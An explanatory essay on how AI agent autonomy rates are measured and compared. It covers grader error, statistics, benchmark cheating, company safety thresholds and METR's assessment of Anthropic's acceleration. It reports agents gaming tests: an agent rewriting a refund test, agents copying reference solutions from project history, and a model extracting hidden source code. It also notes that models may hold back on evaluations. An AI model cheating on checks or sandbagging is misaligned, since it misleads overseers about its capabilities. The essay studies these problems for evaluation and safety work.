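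The formula requires people to grade a sample of the same sessions, and a small sample makes the corrected rate uncertain. If people check 100 sessions and find 65 failures, chance alone could move the measured specificity about ten percentage points either way. In the example, the corrected rate would be 24% with a specificity of 70%, and 43% with a specificity of 90%.

The formula works badly with weak graders. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. A grader with 60% sensitivity and 50% specificity gives a denominator of 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate. The formula also couldn't correct the results of the grader that found no defects, because a reported defect rate of zero gives a corrected rate of zero or less,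 no matter how many defects the humans found.

A correction based on one model's sessions may not be accurate for the next model. If a new agent succeeds no more often but writes more convincing reports, the grader might identify only 70% of its failures, and the reported success rate would rise from 44.5% to 51%. People therefore need to grade a new sample whenever the agent changes.

### Sessions without a grade

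When a publisher leaves out sessions with uncertain outcomes, as OpenAI did in its September figures, we can still calculate how far the published rate could be from the rate for all sessions.

For example, imagine a company with 150 sessions. It grades 100 of them and finds 46 successes, so it reports a success rate of 46%. If all 50 ungraded sessions failed, the rate over all sessions would be 46 ÷ 150, or 31%. If all 50 succeeded, it would be 96 ÷ 150, or 64%:

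rate over all sessions = (46 + u) ÷ 150, where u is the number of ungraded successes, between 0 and 50

The 46% figure applies to all sessions only if the ungraded ones succeeded as often as the graded ones, which may not be true. The ungraded sessions may include some that developers abandoned, which would lower the true rate, but also some where a satisfied developer left without commenting, which would raise it.

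The company should pick some of the ungraded sessions at random and ask the developers what happened, because grading more sessions of the kind that are easy to grade wouldn't help. If 6 out of 20 were successes, the best estimate would be 15 successes among all 50 ungraded sessions, and an overall rate of 61 ÷ 150, or about 41%. The range of uncertainty would shrink from 33 percentage points to about 10, or five on either side of the estimate.

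### Agents that pass without doing the task

Some passes are reward hacks. The invoice agent was attempting one when it started rewriting the refund test. Hidden tests prevent this, but an agent may still find the answer somewhere it wasn't supposed to look.

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI measured how often this happens in 3,810 runs that had passed one of five benchmarks. AI models read each run and labelled it a violation only if they found evidence that the agent had deliberately exploited the benchmark or misrepresented its work in a way that affected its grade. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 runs by hand. They agreed with each other on 31, and the AI graders gave the same label to all 31.

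Luo and colleagues examined 49 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that both Claude Opus 4.7 and the later Claude Fable 5 had passed. They found violations on 24% of the tasks for Opus 4.7 and 73% for Fable 5. Often, the agent had found the reference solution in the project's saved history. The rate then fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1, on 36 tasks, and to zero for GPT-6 Astra, on 96 tasks.

A task counted as a violation if the agent cheated in any passing run, so the 73% is a share of tasks, not of runs. The models also had different harnesses and internet access, so the figures don't isolate a model's tendency to cheat. Still, if Fable 5 had gotten no credit for the tasks where it cheated, its 49 passes would have fallen to 13.

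Cheating also depends on the opportunities a benchmark offers. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, the cheating rates for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 were only 1.5% and 3%. Testers can remove an opportunity once they know about it, but Luo and colleagues found that blocking the route an agent had used sometimes left another route to the same answer. They therefore recommend running new attempts after each fix and checking those for cheating.

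Cheating can change a time horizon even more than a success rate. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
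|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as success is wrong if the aim is to measure what the model can do without cheating. But counting every such run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task properly, and it may have cheated on some tasks because that was quicker. Leaving the runs out avoids both problems but left METR without data on several long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

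## Can two published autonomy rates be compared?

How cheating is treated is only one of the choices that can change a published figure. Rates from different publishers usually also differ in their tasks, graders and rules about help, so the higher number doesn't necessarily belong to the better agent. The table compares six of the main published measures.

| Measure | Whose tasks | Unit counted | Help allowed | Grader | What the number means |
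|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | METR's, fixed in advance | Run of a task | None | Mostly automated tests, plus checks for cheating | Human task length at which a model should succeed half the time |
| OpenAI's unassisted success (46%) | Those its researchers delegate | Task of two to four human hours | None | An AI classifier in September; OpenAI updated its method in November | Share of these tasks that agents finish without intervention |
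| Anthropic's AI-led share (26%) | All its model development work, delegated or not | Human working time | Supervision, correction and approval | Claude models | Share of the work that Claude mostly does from a broad request |
| Claude Code running time (about 42 minutes) | Those users delegate | Turn | Any, but a question or interruption ends the turn | None | Length that one turn in a thousand exceeds |
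| Remote Labor Index (41.3%) | Freelancers' past projects | Project | None | Three human evaluators | Share of projects done at least as well as a professional did them |
| SWE-CoWork (8 of 101) | Assignments in a simulated company | Assignment | Answers from simulated colleagues | Hidden tests, all of which must pass | Share of assignments fully completed |

Two publishers can report different rates for the same work if they count different units. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that 73% of tool calls on its public API had a human involved in some way. The study sampled individual tool calls, so an agent that makes many calls counts for more than one that makes few. If people supervise ten jobs of 10 calls each but not an eleventh job of 100 calls, they are involved in 91% of the jobs but only 50% of the calls.

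### Five hours or 42 minutes?

The same study compares two figures that seem to conflict. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person nearly five hours. But in Claude Code, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. A reader might conclude that people let the model do about a seventh of what it can.

Anthropic gives two reasons why the figures don't conflict. METR's hours measure how long a task takes a human, whereas the length of a Claude Code turn is how long it runs, which depends on the speed of the model and the user's computer. METR also tests models in an idealised setting without interruptions or real consequences, while in Claude Code a question or an interruption ends the turn.

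Agents usually work several times faster than people, so the difference in speed could explain the whole gap. In a 42-minute turn, an agent that works seven times as fast as a person can do nearly five hours of human work, and one that works three times as fast can do about two hours' worth.

A time horizon depends on whether the model succeeds, but a long turn counts even if the agent got everything wrong. The 42 minutes also covers all the models people were using in Claude Code, not just Opus 4.5. That figure also depends on how many short requests people make. If users doubled the total number of turns by adding quick questions, the 99.9th percentile would drop to what had been the 99.8th, even if they gave the agent just as many long jobs as before.

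Anthropic says in a footnote that it does not "attempt to reason across these metrics", but in the main text it concludes that the metrics together suggest people give models less freedom than the models can handle. The gap between five hours and 42 minutes is not evidence for that conclusion, though it may be true. Estimating how long a person would need for the work in the longest turns would provide better evidence. If most of those turns contained an hour of human work, users would be giving Claude much shorter tasks than METR does, though perhaps only because they didn't have longer ones.

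### 46% at OpenAI or 26% at Anthropic?

The gap between OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's agents are 20 percentage points ahead. The two figures look easier to compare because both are percentages and both describe AI research at a leading company.

The two companies could remove several of the differences by publishing more data. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's 46% for October, while Anthropic's share is for August, so OpenAI could calculate its August rate. It could also include tasks of every length and weight them by human time, as Anthropic does. Anthropic could report how much of the work Claude led needed no correction. Both companies could give a sample of their records to the same outside graders.

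The two figures would still measure different quantities. A task that needs a correction, like the invoice bug, can count towards Anthropic's figure but not OpenAI's. The denominators also differ, because OpenAI divides by the tasks researchers gave to agents, while Anthropic divides by all the work, including work no agent touched.

One company could report both numbers in the same month. Suppose a lab has 100 jobs that would each take a person three hours. Its researchers delegate 50 to agents and do the rest themselves. The agents finish 23 without intervention and lead three more that need corrections.

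unassisted success rate = 23 ÷ 50 = 46%

AI-led share = (23 + 3) ÷ 100 = 26%

A few months later, the researchers also delegate 40 harder jobs that they used to do themselves. The agents finish only four of these without intervention but lead another 16 with corrections. The agents now do more of the lab's work, but their unassisted success rate has fallen by 16 percentage points, to 30% (27 ÷ 90). The AI-led share has risen by 20 points, to 46% (46 ÷ 100).

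The example assumes that the agent leads every job it finishes without intervention, which isn't always true. If a researcher's request spells out each step, the agent may need no further help, but on Epoch AI's scale it would only be collaborating. Anthropic also assigns levels to categories of work, so a few jobs that Claude led in a category where people mostly direct the work would not count.

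Company policy also affects the two rates differently. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if AI companies agree to coordinate the pace of development. If such an agreement barred agents from certain kinds of research, Anthropic's AI-led share would fall, but the agents' success rate on the remaining tasks might not change.

The two companies could be compared properly, because OpenAI already uses Epoch AI's task list and Anthropic uses Epoch AI's scale. Epoch AI hoped the list would give AI companies a common vocabulary. If OpenAI rated all of its research on the same scale and weighted it by human time, its AI-led share would measure the same quantity as Anthropic's. Each company would still be grading itself, so the same evaluators should rate a sample of work from both.

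### What changes the score when the model stays the same?

A published score applies to a model with particular settings. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, a web page that ranks agents on three sets of tasks, therefore plots each variant of a coding agent separately. Users can sort the results by model or by the agent software that runs it.

The harness can change both how many tasks an agent completes and how much help it needs, but the size of the effect varies. Harness changes cut interventions per session by 4.2% in Wink's live trial and cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 in Kolluri and colleagues' office tasks. However, harness changes explained little of the January revision to METR's time horizons.

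Testers disagree about which harness to use. Lassiter and Bent describe the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a 2025 project that runs agents through one shared harness on nine benchmarks. This makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models. But a shared harness may suit one model better than another, and METR picks a harness for each model. A buyer should probably care most about how each product scores in its own harness, since that is what they will use. A researcher studying progress in models also needs scores from a shared harness.

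Permissions matter because an agent can't finish a task if it can't take a necessary step. An agent without internet access may fail to install a missing program, and one that needs approval to run commands may wait overnight for a reply.

Safety restrictions can change which model does the work. When a provider's safety system stops a model from continuing a coding task, Artificial Analysis records whether the attempt ended or another model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, finished it. Suppose a new model completes 57 of 100 tasks and its replacement completes three that the new model was stopped from finishing. Customers get a 60% success rate, but the new model's own rate is 57%. Providers can also change these restrictions, so the same test might give a different score a month later.

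The computing budget limits how long an agent can search, test and start again. If an agent could complete 60 of 100 tasks but needs more than $5 for 15 of those 60, a tester with a $5 limit per task will report 45%. Budgets in real use can change quickly. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, was 62% higher in October than in September. OpenAI's figures don't show how much this affected the agents' success rate.

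A larger budget doesn't always help. For example, the research agent that abandoned all its ideas within 14 hours would probably have spent the extra money defending the wrong conclusion.

One way to account for effort is to give less credit for expensive successes. Lassiter and Bent describe a measure that does this for agents that have to find their way to a place:

score = average of (success × shortest path ÷ path taken)

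An agent scores 0 if it fails, 1 if it succeeds by the shortest path, and 0.5 if it succeeds by a path twice as long. A coding version could replace distance with cost. If a task should cost $2, an agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks at $4 each would score 0.3, while one that succeeds on 40% at $2 each would score 0.4. But somebody has to decide what each task should cost, and a company that urgently needs working code may not mind paying $4. Publishing the success rate at several budgets is more useful because buyers can choose the budget that suits them.

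The number of attempts can change a score more than any of this. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing each task and every attempt is independent, it will succeed at least once in three attempts 87.5% of the time. Real attempts are less independent. GPT-5's results on METR's two-hour tasks, for example, were split about equally between always, sometimes and never succeeding. If we treat "sometimes" as a 50% chance, the same three attempts per task give three different rates:

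| How a publisher combines three attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All three must succeed | 37.5% |
| Average of the three | 50% |
| At least one must succeed | 62.5% |

Artificial Analysis averages a model's results across attempts, which makes the score less dependent on luck without raising it. Counting the best of three attempts is fair only if something can identify that attempt without human help. In a benchmark the hidden tests do this, but in a real project a developer may have to read all three versions.

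Combining several benchmarks involves a similar choice about how to weight them. Artificial Analysis gives equal weight to three sets of 132, 66 and 124 tasks, so one task in the smallest set counts as much as two in the largest. An agent that scores 60%, 80% and 40% on them gets an index score of 60 but completes 56% of all the tasks.

### How much of a difference could be chance?

Suppose a company analyses 1,000 sessions and finds a success rate of 46%. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is:

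margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.46 and n = 1,000, the margin is 3.1 percentage points. But this formula assumes the sessions are independent, and sessions from the same user usually aren't. One user may write clear requests for a tidy, well-tested project, while another asks for vague changes to a confusing program. If the agent fails in several of the second user's sessions, it will probably fail in the next one too.

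Statisticians describe this dependence with a within-user correlation, ρ. At ρ = 0, one session's result tells us nothing about the same user's other sessions. At ρ = 1, all of a user's sessions have the same result, so 20 sessions are worth no more than one. If each user contributes m sessions, the effective sample size is:

effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the 1,000 sessions come from 50 users with 20 sessions each, and ρ is 0.2, the effective sample is 1,000 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 1,000 ÷ 4.8, or about 208. Using 208 in the first formula gives a margin of 6.8 points instead of 3.1.

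Collecting more sessions from the same people hardly helps, but collecting them from more people does:

| Sessions | Users | Effective sample | Margin on 46% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 208 | 6.8 points |
| 100,000 | 50 | 250 | 6.2 points |
| 1,000 | 500 | 833 | 3.4 points |

Real users don't all contribute equally, which makes the problem worse. If ten of the 50 users have 80 sessions each and the other 40 have five each, the effective sample falls to about 72 and the margin grows to 11.5 points. (For uneven groups, m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared session counts divided by the total number of sessions, which is 65 here.)

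OpenAI required at least 50 sessions and 50 users for each point on its September chart, so one researcher could not supply all the data. But a point based on one session from each of 50 people would still have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Anthropic's study of expertise covers far more data, about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people, or 1.7 per person. If the sessions were evenly spread and ρ were 0.2, the effective sample would be about 350,000. Chance would then hardly matter, and classifier errors would be a much bigger concern.

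Repeated runs of one benchmark task depend on each other in the same way. In the GPT-5 example, where two-thirds of the tasks have the same result on every run, the correlation between runs of the same task is about 0.67. Six runs of one task then give about as much information as single runs of 1.4 different tasks.

Chance matters even more when we compare two rates, because both have sampling error. Suppose one product has a success rate of 46% and another has 53%, each based on 1,000 sessions from its own 50 users. If we treat the sessions as independent, the margin of error on the difference is 4.4 points, so the second product seems clearly better. If sessions from the same user are correlated with ρ = 0.2, the margin is 9.6 points, and a seven-point difference could easily be due to chance.

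### What would a fair comparison require?

Two autonomy rates are comparable only if they count the same outcome, on the same tasks or random samples of the same work, with the same rules about help. The graders also need to be equally strict with both agents, and both agents need the same budget and number of attempts. Even then, a difference between the rates is meaningful only if it is larger than the measurement error.

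These conditions are easiest to meet within one company. A software company choosing between agents A and B could pick 200 jobs at random from its finished work, including jobs that developers would never have given to an agent, and save the code as it was before each job. A developer who doesn't know which agents are in the test would write one request per job. Taking only a few jobs from each project would reduce the dependence between jobs.

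Both agents would get the same time and spending limits, the same access to tools and the internet, and three attempts at each job. They would do every job in two sets of runs, one with nobody available and one with a person who answers the agent's questions from a prepared sheet but never volunteers anything. Comparing the two sets of runs would show how much each agent gains from asking, without penalising an agent for a sensible question or rewarding it for having a more attentive user.

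This adds up to 2,400 runs, which would take people 600 hours to grade at 15 minutes each. The company could have an AI model grade everything and ask developers to grade 240 runs at random, which would take 60 hours. The developers shouldn't know which agent produced the work. The company should then adjust A's and B's scores separately for the AI grader's errors, in case it wrongly passes one agent's work more often than the other's.

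Using the same jobs for both agents also reduces the effect of chance. Suppose that, on their first unassisted attempts at 200 jobs, both agents succeed on 80, only A succeeds on 30, only B succeeds on 16, and both fail on 74. A's rate is 55% and B's is 48%. If each agent had worked on its own random set of 200 jobs, the margin of error on the seven-point difference would be 9.8 points. With the same jobs it is 6.6 points, because neither agent could have had an easier set and their results matched on 154 jobs. A is therefore probably better, though perhaps only slightly.

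The result would apply to this company's work at the time of the test, with these two harnesses. It wouldn't show how much developers would trust each agent or how well they would choose jobs for it. To find that out, the company could randomly assign developers to A or B for a month and measure how much of their total work gets done. Counting only the delegated jobs would again let the developers' choices affect the rate.

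For outsiders, the safest comparison is often between two figures that the same publisher produced with the same method. OpenAI's rates for March (23%) and October (46%) meet that condition, but its September chart used an older method.

### What should a publisher disclose?

A reader can't tell whether two rates meet these conditions unless both publishers disclose:

- who chose the tasks, and which tasks the rate leaves out
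- what counts as one task, and whether long tasks count for more
- where any human-time estimates came from
- which human acts count as interventions, and when counting starts and stops
- who or what graded the work, how often people disagreed with the grader, and how many outcomes were uncertain
- the versions of the model and harness, the permissions, the budget, and any other model that took over
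- the number of attempts, and how the publisher combined them
- the number of tasks, users and projects, with a margin of error that allows for dependence between them
- the dates covered, and any change in method since the last published figure
- whether the publisher withheld anything that affects the conclusions, as METR did in its assessment of Anthropic

OpenAI's September account meets some of these requirements. OpenAI explains whom it counts as a researcher and which points it left off its chart, and says its data cover most but not all use of coding agents. But it doesn't define an intervention or report how often its classifier was wrong.

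Some of this information takes almost no effort to publish. The appendix to Anthropic's February study includes the full instructions the company gave Claude for classifying tool calls. Another company could apply the same instructions to its own logs, and the two sets of results would at least share a definition of human involvement.

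## What can an autonomy rate tell safety teams and regulators?

Software companies compare autonomy rates to choose between agents. Safety teams and regulators worry that agents may take over the research that produces the next AI models, and that AI models might then improve faster than people can check what the agents are doing.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Suppose a lab's researchers can properly review 500 code changes a week, and agents raise the number of changes from 400 to 1,200. Then 700 changes go in each week without a proper review. The researchers may also get worse at reviewing, because people who no longer write the code lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors in it. But automation can also narrow the gap.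 Agents leave fuller records than people do, a company can monitor agents more closely than staff would accept for themselves, and researchers who write less code have more time to review.

The danger also depends on which research speeds up most. Chan and colleagues think safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear AI systems could advance faster than people's ability to control them. OpenAI hopes an automated researcher could also work on safety, but says it cannot assume safety will keep pace.

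### What the companies' thresholds measure

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks describing the capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. The table compares the thresholds for automated AI research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, in Cotra's paraphrase), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

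| Threshold | What would meet it | Autonomy or speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress runs twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | Speed |
| OpenAI, High | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have in 2024 | Neither directly; it measures usefulness |
| OpenAI, Critical | A "superhuman research-scientist" agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Either |
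| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Speed |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at a similar cost | Autonomy |

None of these thresholds is an unassisted success rate or a time horizon. A very high success rate across a research team's work would be evidence that an agent was close to Google DeepMind's automation threshold, but weaker evidence about the speed thresholds. A lab could double its pace with agents that never finish a task alone, if they speed up its researchers enough. It could also hand all its maintenance to autonomous agents and barely speed up, because a shortage of computing power is delaying its experiments.

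Anthropic also once used an autonomy threshold. Under its 2024 policy, a model met the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The current policy, version 3.4, took effect in July 2026.

A threshold's consequences matter as much as its wording. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and that a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. But restricting one model doesn't necessarily slow the lab. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early signs that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week, but OpenAI found that work on other models used about 85% of the computing power this freed.

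California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework but leaves them to define their own thresholds. The EU's AI Act lists a model's level of autonomy among the criteria for deciding whether it poses a systemic risk, and the accompanying code of practice tells developers to consider whether a model can automate AI research. Neither California's law nor the EU's code sets a maximum autonomy rate.

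OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets these two sets of rules, has risk tiers for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has no tier for automated research, and the closest is loss of control. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that frameworks like these have been a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, so the companies' definitions still matter to regulators.

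### From a share of tasks to a faster lab

Suppose agents took over 46% of a lab's working time and the rest of the work took as long as before. A job that used to take 100 hours would take 54:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.46) = 1.85

A lab that fully automated 46% of its working hours, and spent no time writing requests or checking the results, would work less than twice as fast as before.

OpenAI's 46% is a share of delegated tasks that would each take a person two to four hours. Suppose a researcher with a 40-hour week delegates four three-hour tasks. Agents finish 46% of that work, which saves 5.5 hours, but the researcher spends 1.5 hours writing the requests and checking the results. The week's work takes 36 hours instead of 40, a speed-up of 1.11.

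The true speed-up could also be larger than 1.85, because the remaining work may take less time too. An agent may do most of a task it fails to finish, and it can help a researcher think through an experiment without taking over any task.

METR researcher Thomas Kwa avoids counting tasks and starts from output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) uses a standard economic model, called Cobb-Douglas, to estimate how much more research this represents:

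researcher speed-up = M^β

M is the factor by which code output grows, and β is the share of their time researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the speed-up is √8, or 2.83. It is much less than eight because code is only one input to research, and each extra piece of code adds less if the other inputs don't grow.

In the extreme case, extra code is useless without more of the rest of the work. If coding took half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could only double output, by the same arithmetic as the 1.85 limit. Kwa argues that Anthropic can't be in this situation, because its researchers would then have had no reason to write eight times as much code.

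That argument depends on them spending their time sensibly. Kwa acknowledges that some may write code because it has become fun, or build tools that hardly matter, such as an elaborate diagram of a project's tasks. AI also tends to write longer code. An earlier METR experiment gave a rough estimate of 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, which would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. A more detailed version of the model, in which AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, then gives a researcher speed-up of 1.84 to 2.08 times. Kwa's central guess is about 2.5 times, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions.

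Because research also needs computing power, Kwa converts the researcher speed-up into a pace of progress with a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed-up in progress = (speed-up in labour)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If growth in computing power is excluded, a 2.83-fold speed-up in labour makes progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress requires a 3.5-fold speed-up in labour. Automating 46% of working time would speed up labour 1.85-fold, which would make progress only 1.4 times as fast.

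Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress takes four to nine times as much labour. This is higher than the other estimate because it accounts for progress that comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms. If training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Both estimates start from reasonable assumptions but differ by a factor of up to 2.5, so anyone who converts an autonomy rate into a pace of progress should publish their formula.

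### Timing developers with and without AI

An experiment can measure time savings directly. In early 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers choose tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial, and they took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

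METR thinks the true savings were larger, because the developers who gained most from AI were the least willing to take part. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Letting developers choose which tasks to submit to a trial can hide most of AI's effect on speed. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer submits only tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no speed-up. Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers would start an agent on a task and work on something else while they waited.

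METR therefore calls these data very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up and is changing the study design. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the data suggest newer models "cause material acceleration". The developers' own accounts support this claim, but the measured intervals don't establish it.

Surveys are cheaper but depend on people's guesses. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. On three questions about how much AI had increased the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. The speed and value estimates differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of three days but add little value because the project hardly needed one.

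METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR suspects they knew about its earlier finding and corrected for it. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public results of two of them and is confident that both were exaggerating. The survey used a convenience sample, and about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample can't represent technical workers in general.

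### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 by measuring the pace of progress directly instead of inferring it from time savings. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment between mid-August and the end of October. They held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores and figures on computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

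The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that this score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in the last year as it would have made in two years at its earlier pace.

METR's overall judgement is less precise than that interval suggests. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is better read as METR's judgement than as a confidence interval, because it allows for errors in the method as well as for chance, although Mowshowitz (2026) calls it a confidence interval in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

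Errors in the method could be large. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the ratio varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thinks the ratio may be lower in that case either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

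The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see steady progress apart from one sudden jump in early 2026. The unreleased models don't fit that pattern, and adding recent unreleased models helped raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who can test only released models would therefore have underestimated the acceleration.

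METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. It found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can examine the benchmark trend, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, according to Cotra, and the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. A regulator would need those parts most, since a lab speeding up because it bought more chips presents a different problem from one speeding up because of its agents.

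The assessment is also the best evidence that autonomy and speed are different. In August, Anthropic rated none of its research as fully autonomous and about a quarter as AI-led, yet METR found that progress had roughly doubled. A regulator who waited for full autonomy before becoming concerned would have missed the speedup.

### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low. But in the private version Anthropic also called it plausible that the overall speedup had already exceeded a factor of two.

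Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Brinsa says METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". Both descriptions are true, but a reader who knows that the threshold is two will take "not yet" to mean that the acceleration is still some way below it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but METR thinks those models may plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR also found the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Cotra, who had no part in the assessment, concludes from it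 that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic says in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The dispute is partly about what the threshold requires. If progress has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. In Cotra's paraphrase, overall progress has to double and AI has to be a plausible explanation, so a factor of 1.8 from AI could be enough. But Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, used the phrase "AI-attributable doubling". Read strictly, that phrase requires AI to supply the whole factor of two, so 1.8 would fall short.

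METR compares the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. If AI was already helping noticeably in 2025, METR's baseline is too fast and the true acceleration is greater than METR's estimate. If Anthropic progressed unusually quickly for a time before AI contributed much, the threshold is harder to reach than METR's baseline would make it.

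The plausible range is 1.3 to 3, so no measurement now available can distinguish 1.8 from the threshold of 2. A company could decide in advance what it will do when the range includes the threshold. The cautious rule would be to treat the threshold as crossed until better evidence shows otherwise. If the company instead waited until the whole range was above 2, the estimate would have reached perhaps 3 or 4, and the safeguards would be late.

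### Everyday use and the most a model can do

Risk thresholds concern what could happen, so safety teams and regulators need to measure the most a model can do with good tools, a large budget and many attempts. A manager estimating how much time an agent will save should look instead at its performance on ordinary requests with ordinary budgets, because that is what the company will get.

An agent's success rate on a single attempt can be much lower than its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of finding an improvement to a training method. It would look nearly useless in a log of daily work. But if a program can recognise a real improvement, the lab can run the agent 100 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%. The lab needs only one success, and it can use the result in every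 later model.

A typical rate also covers only the work people requested. If nobody asked an agent to plan a training run, its success rate can't show whether it could. Averages also hide the heaviest users. In figures OpenAI published in September, researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth of agents a day, over ten times the median researcher's use. A safety team should care more about these heavy users because they come closer to finding the model's limits.

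Testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model before deciding that it is below a threshold. This has become harder. METR's *Progress Report* says that AI systems are typically aware when someone is testing them and may hold back on evaluations. A poor result is good evidence that a model is below the threshold only if the model did not hold back.

A publisher should treat failures differently in a productivity study than in a risk assessment. In a productivity study, an agent that can't finish a task because it lacks permission to install a program has failed, since the user didn't get the work. In a risk assessment, the tester should grant the permission and rerun the task. Otherwise the company may conclude that the model can't do something when the harness prevented it.

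### A successful agent can still be unsafe

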